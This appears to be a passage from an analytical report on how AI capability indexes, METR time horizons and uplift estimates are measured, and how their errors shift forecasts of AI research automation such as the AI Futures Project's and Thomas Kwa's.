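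Using the same judge on several benchmarks can introduce shared errors. GPT-5.6 Luna grades GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together make up 30% of the Artificial Analysis index. If it misread a new model's style of answer and scored the model four points too low on each benchmark, the model's total would fall by 1.2 points. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, judges FrontierCode. AA-Briefcase is better protected against this because its panels use models from three companies.

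Training aimed at benchmarks can push many scores up together. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, its index would understate how far those models trail the leading closed ones. Private questions help, and in September Artificial Analysis doubled the weight it gives to held-out test sets, to 40%. But private questions don't remove the benchmarks' shared bias towards work that is easy to check. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* also doubts that distortions would mostly cancel, even in an enormous collection of tasks.

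### What happens when a component is replaced

A saturated benchmark shrinks the gain in an index, because models score almost the same on it. Suppose an index averages two benchmarks, and an old model scores 95% and 40% while a new one scores 96% and 50%. The index rises from 67.5 to 73, a gain of 5.5 points. If the builder replaces the saturated benchmark with a harder one, on which the old model scores 20% and the new one 35%, the index rises from 30 to 42.5, a gain of 12.5 points.

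Both gains are correct, but a point on the second index represents less improvement than a point on the first, and a different kind of improvement. Linking can put two versions on one scale, but it can't make the new benchmark measure the same skill as the old one. Artificial Analysis's index went through nine numbered versions between January and November 2026, and none of the January components is still in it unchanged.

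Replacing benchmarks in an index can also distort comparisons with older models. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed. Artificial Analysis discourages comparing those models directly with others on that test, because the selection may be biased against them. A trend line that starts with them could be too steep.

Epoch AI avoids abrupt breaks by keeping old benchmarks and refitting the index when new results arrive. A model's index value can therefore shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. The mix of subjects can still change over time, since adding many new programming benchmarks will favour models that are good at programming.

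### Whether the steps are equal

Even with perfect graders, a ten-point gain might not mean the same thing everywhere on an index. Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argues in *General capability* (2026) that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. The Celsius scale does, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Without equal steps, a chart can show which model is better but not whether progress is speeding up.

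In the Epoch index, a logistic curve sets the distance between scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, scores of 27% and 50% are one unit apart, and scores of 50% and 88% are two units apart. Epoch AI assumed this spacing. The index's own paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also tests a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and Lewis points out that it fitted the scores about as well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve).

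Lewis accepts that using a different curve mostly changes the details. The larger worry is the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores establish little more than the order of the models.

Grading errors are a reason to doubt that assumption. If a grader rejects 20% of correct answers, its benchmark levels off at 80% instead of 100%. With ARC-AGI's slope, a model that answers 95% of questions correctly would then score 76%, which would place it 5.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty instead of 14. Results on other benchmarks would raise the estimate, but would not fully correct it if those benchmarks had similar ceilings.

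Lewis also argues that benchmarks change along with the models, because benchmark builders design tests to separate the models of the day. If newer tests do this more sharply than older ones, steady progress can look like acceleration. The Epoch index began to rise faster in 2024, when companies were introducing reasoning models and benchmark builders were releasing many reasoning tests. Lewis found that benchmarks released since then had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones.

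METR's time horizons sped up at about the same time, but they may not independently confirm the acceleration. Lewis suggests that they may share the distortion, because METR's short early tasks probably separate models less sharply than its longer ones. The time horizons are also one of the Epoch index's 59 benchmarks. Lewis calls the distortion explanation far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may separate models more sharply, and if so, the statistical model would have accounted for this correctly.

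Time horizons have clear units, but Lewis doubts that equal numbers of minutes are equal steps in capability. METR's estimate rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If every minute were an equal step, that increase would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it adds that other quantities need not change linearly with the index. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. A straight line on Epoch AI's chart and an exponential curve on METR's can therefore describe the same progress.

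The best reply to Lewis is that many uses of an index don't need equal steps. An index value implies an expected score on each benchmark, which can be tested whatever a "point" means. An analyst can also refit the index with several plausible curves and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them. The order of models released a year apart would almost certainly stay the same, but a claim that progress doubled in speed in 2024 might not hold. Lewis has the stronger case on claims of that kind.

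Epoch AI calls the work an early attempt to combine benchmarks. The possible improvements it lists include more comparable scores across models and better ways to detect gradual accelerations, since its paper looked only for a single point where the trend changed. Lewis prefers economic indicators such as spending and employment, which directly measure something people care about, but these respond late to AI and also reflect many other things.

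## Forecasts built on these measurements

A time horizon becomes a forecast when somebody extends its trend to a level that they think matters. If the best horizon is H, the doubling time is D and the target is H*, then:

time to reach H* = D × log₂(H* / H)

Going from 40 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes 5.6 doublings. That would take 20 months at METR's November pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, or 24 months at the 4.3 months per doubling that Jonas Moss estimated from METR's earlier data.

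| Target, starting from 40 hours | Doublings | Months at D = 3.6 | Months at D = 4.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 2.3 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 hours | 5.6 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 4.0 |
| 20,000 hours | 9.0 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 6.3 |

An error in D therefore shifts the forecast date more for more distant targets, but an error in the level shifts every date by the same amount. If METR's paid participants were all unusually slow or fast, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, so at D = 3.6 months the date would move by about 4.3 months, whether the target is 200 hours or 20,000.

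An error that affects only the newest models distorts the forecast more because it changes both H and D. In the earlier comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-6 Astra, cutting the newer model's horizon from 40 hours to 20 lengthened the doubling time from four months to more than nine. The predicted wait for a 2,000-hour horizon would then grow from 23 months to more than five years.

The formula also assumes that the doubling time, D, stays constant. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the trend would reach 2,000 hours in 16 months and any longer target within 36. If each took 10% longer, 2,000 hours would take 26 months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing spending, but still gives a median estimate of three years to artificial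 general intelligence.

### A forecast overtaken within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, was then at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, but Cotra set the median at 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Cotra put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40.

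METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in March that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. The estimate was noisy, so Cotra also counted the tasks the model had solved. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

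The January median implies a doubling time of about five months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same starting point leads to about 44 hours. METR's existing data already showed the faster pace, with horizons doubling every 109 days from 2024 onwards, even on the old task set. The underestimate came from giving too much weight to the slower growth before 2024, and the graders contributed little to it.

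In March, Cotra guessed that agents would have a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it. METR estimated in November that the best models had a horizon of about a work week. If GPT-6 Astra had a 40-hour horizon when OpenAI released it in September, a doubling every 3.6 months would give about 80 hours at the end of December, which is closer to the March guess than to the January one.

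### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had.

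The model uses METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) an Automated Coder would need. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an Automated Coder must have, and the trend shows how much more effective compute it would take to reach that horizon.

By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give several reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had switched to METR's revised task set and added new models. Kokotajlo had shortened the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months. He had also cut the required horizon, measured at 80% success, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

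Three working years (6,000 hours) is 12.6 doublings from an 80% horizon of one hour. Under the plain formula, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 19 months, and the lower requirement by another six. The full model gives different dates because it also lets progress speed up as AI automates research.

Part of the revision came from a change in how the same models were measured. METR's new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, a difference of about eight months over 12.6 doublings.

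By August the group had lost confidence in time horizons as an anchor. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that forecasters disagree strongly about whether the trend will accelerate.

They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

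time = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

U is the uplift today and U* is the uplift of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median values are 2 for U, 20 for U* and five months for the doubling time D. These values imply 4.2 doublings over 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The uplift estimate also has to come from people. METR's study of software developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated 4 on average, which Lifland and colleagues think is probably too high. In the August calculation, an uplift of 1.2 gives a forecast of May 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

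According to the surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues argue that employees' optimism would distort the growth rate only if it had been increasing. This is right if optimism inflates the gain by a constant factor, because that factor cancels out when the doubling time is calculated. But employees could well have become more optimistic as coding agents became popular.

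The three forecasters saw the same evidence but gave medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 for the Automated Coder. A 2.3-fold error in every horizon could not produce a spread this wide.

### A model without time horizons

METR's Thomas Kwa, who led the original time-horizon study, built a forecast that does not use time horizons. The model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa objects that one parameter in the larger model, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

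Kwa's model predicts f, the share of AI research and development that AI can do:

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

C is compute, S is software efficiency, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and v controls how quickly automation rises with effective compute. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so research labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f).

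Kwa acknowledges that the inputs are educated guesses. They include an f between 25% and 50% for January 2026, which means an uplift of 1.33 to 2. Software efficiency is assumed to grow fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together. Raising f from 50% to 73% is assumed to take a 4-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute (1.5 to 4.2 natural-log units).

As a rough calculation, if growth holds at 13-fold a year and v takes its middle value, f rises from 37.5% to 99% in 5.7 years. Starting f at 25% or 50% changes this only to 6.3 or 5.1 years, while varying v across its range changes it from three years to more than eight. In Kwa's own simulations, v also mattered far more than the starting share of automation.

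The best way to learn v is to measure uplift at two dates, but errors in those measurements can shift the forecast by years. Suppose uplift was 1.6 in January 2026. If it reached 2 in July and f kept growing at that rate on the model's scale, AI would do 99% of the work by early 2031. If uplift instead reached 3 in July, the same calculation gives early 2028.

In a July note, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. METR's study with project maintainers is a reason to doubt this assumption, since the maintainers often rejected AI code that had passed its tests. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

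### The index behind "twice as fast"

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a capability index instead. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

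Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

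Errors near October 2025, when the two periods meet, matter most. Recent growth is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (dprkay, 2026). That is 1.9 times the earlier growth, which must therefore have been about 15 points a year. If scores around October 2025 were three points too low, perhaps because of faulty answer keys, correcting them would lower the later growth to 26 points a year and raise the earlier growth to 17, reducing the ratio to 1.5. METR fits lines through many models, which reduces the effect of an error in any one model's score but not of an error they share.

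A change in the kind of model can also look like faster research. Anthropic introduced a new tier of models, called Mythos, during the recent period. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the data well. But METR's assessment rules out a jump with no change in the growth rate.

The index is also subject to Gregory Lewis's objection that a point at the top may not represent the same improvement as a point lower down. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration draws on interviews, staffing figures and internal usage data, not on the index.

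Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep information from other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### How one estimate moved a forecast

Five days after the assessment came out, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates that the pace had doubled and that AI was responsible for 80% of the speedup to calculate an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They all now expected 2027 to bring the Superhuman AI Researcher, a system a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. In August, the most bullish forecaster had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

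They call METR's report the biggest influence on the change. They also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as high as 1.7 by November, even with the most aggressive settings. A surprise that large suggests that the model was wrong, the estimate was too high, or both. When they kept only the simulated futures with an acceleration of 1.7 in November, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May made the date later, because it implied slower growth between May and November.

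Such a calculation depends heavily on the November figure. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 multiplies the excess over normal speed by 3.5, which is 1.8 doublings in six months. If the November value were 1.4, which is well within METR's own range for the total acceleration, the excess would have doubled only once.

Lifland and colleagues also ran several simpler extrapolations. The one based on research taste, meaning skill at choosing and designing experiments, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's data on how many tasks it had automated gave late 2027, and employees' reports of uplift gave mid-2028. These are only partly independent checks, since several draw on Anthropic's data and its staff's judgements.

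### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam argues that such forecasts use the wrong starting point. In Naam's November 2026 comparison, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, at 80% success, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The internal figures come from an OpenAI post that November and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The gap is wider for the best model available on 1 September, whose horizon Naam puts at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes.

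OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, announced that the company had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This doesn't necessarily contradict the twelve-minute figure, because an agent can manage some multi-day tasks under direction and still fail more than a fifth of ordinary half-hour requests.

Naam estimates the long horizons in the comparison by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons, so any error in the index or the conversion carries over to the estimates.

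The internal horizons depend on different graders. In the September post, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether researchers' requests had succeeded, and sorted the requests by the estimated time a person would need. It left out requests whose outcome was unclear, which are probably the ones that need the most judgement. People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful 4–8-hour tasks, whereas METR's agents work alone. This difference makes the models look more capable in the internal figures.

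Several other differences make the internal horizons shorter. The 80% threshold magnifies them:

- **Noisy time estimates flatten the success curve.** With the typical slope in METR's data, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. If the slope were half as steep, it would be a twenty-fifth.
- **Some requests can't succeed.** They may be impossible or badly specified, or the classifier may wrongly mark them as failures. With METR's typical slope, 10% of such requests would make the 80% horizon 2.2 times shorter, and 19% would make it 33 times shorter. At 20% there would be no 80% horizon at all.
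- **The 80% horizon has two meanings.** An internal success rate covers easy and hard tasks of the same length, and by that definition Moss's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was far below METR's.

Naam responds to the objection about impossible tasks in an addendum. Still, a 19% rate is plausible, since maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged.

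Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a much smaller gap, estimating that the 50% horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. That estimate and Naam's could both be right if success rates on internal work fall very slowly as tasks get longer, with an 80% horizon about 1/66 as long as the 50% one.

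The effect on a forecast depends on which gap is relevant and whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, so it would delay each milestone by about 18 months at D = 3.6 months. A constant two- or three-fold gap would delay each one by four to six months. Redwood Research saw no sign that its gap was growing quickly. Naam believes that the gap is widening, which would also make D wrong and delay distant milestones much more.

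Naam's evidence for a widening gap covers June to October. At METR's pace, horizons should have a little more than doubled in those four months, and a change of that size is easy to miss at an 80% threshold. The September post shows that researchers handed over longer and higher-level work as the year went on, so the success rate could have stayed flat even if the agents improved. From 7 August, OpenAI confined its strongest model, Astra, to higher-security research environments, which may have kept it out of some everyday work.

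Naam has good reason to warn that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to which tasks staff can hand over and get back finished 80% of the time. But the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios are poor estimates of how far benchmarks overstate ability, because the threshold and the grading could account for much of each ratio.

### What the milestone means

Better measurement could narrow the errors described so far. It would not help with a forecast that aims at the wrong target.

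Cotra doubts that very long tasks are a distinct kind of difficulty. People can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, but they routinely divide projects of several months among themselves. If agents could divide work perfectly, those that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, partly because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. A METR colleague proposed instead measuring the calendar time that a large team would need.

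With a doubling time (D) of 3.6 months, the trend goes from 40 hours to 80 in less than four months and to 2,000 in about 20 months. Setting the target at 2,000 hours instead of 80 delays the forecast date by more than 16 months, about four times the shift caused by a 2.3-fold error in every horizon. Kokotajlo made a similar choice when he reduced the requirement for an Automated Coder from three years to one. Opus 4.6's results prompted the change, but they could not show what an Automated Coder needs.

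Milestones that companies set for themselves have the same problem. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It requires that overall progress be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that the acceleration plausibly come from AI. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed its early warning threshold.

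The estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could be above or below 2. Even with a precise estimate, the choice of baseline would matter. METR compared recent growth with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If growth was faster than average for part of those 19 months, recent growth would fall further short of double.

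Whether OpenAI met its September 2026 goal of a "research intern" also depends on how much human help is allowed. The definition includes the words "under human direction", and agents often needed steering on tasks of only four to eight hours. Someone who counts that steering as direction will agree that OpenAI met the goal. The same question will arise for the company's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
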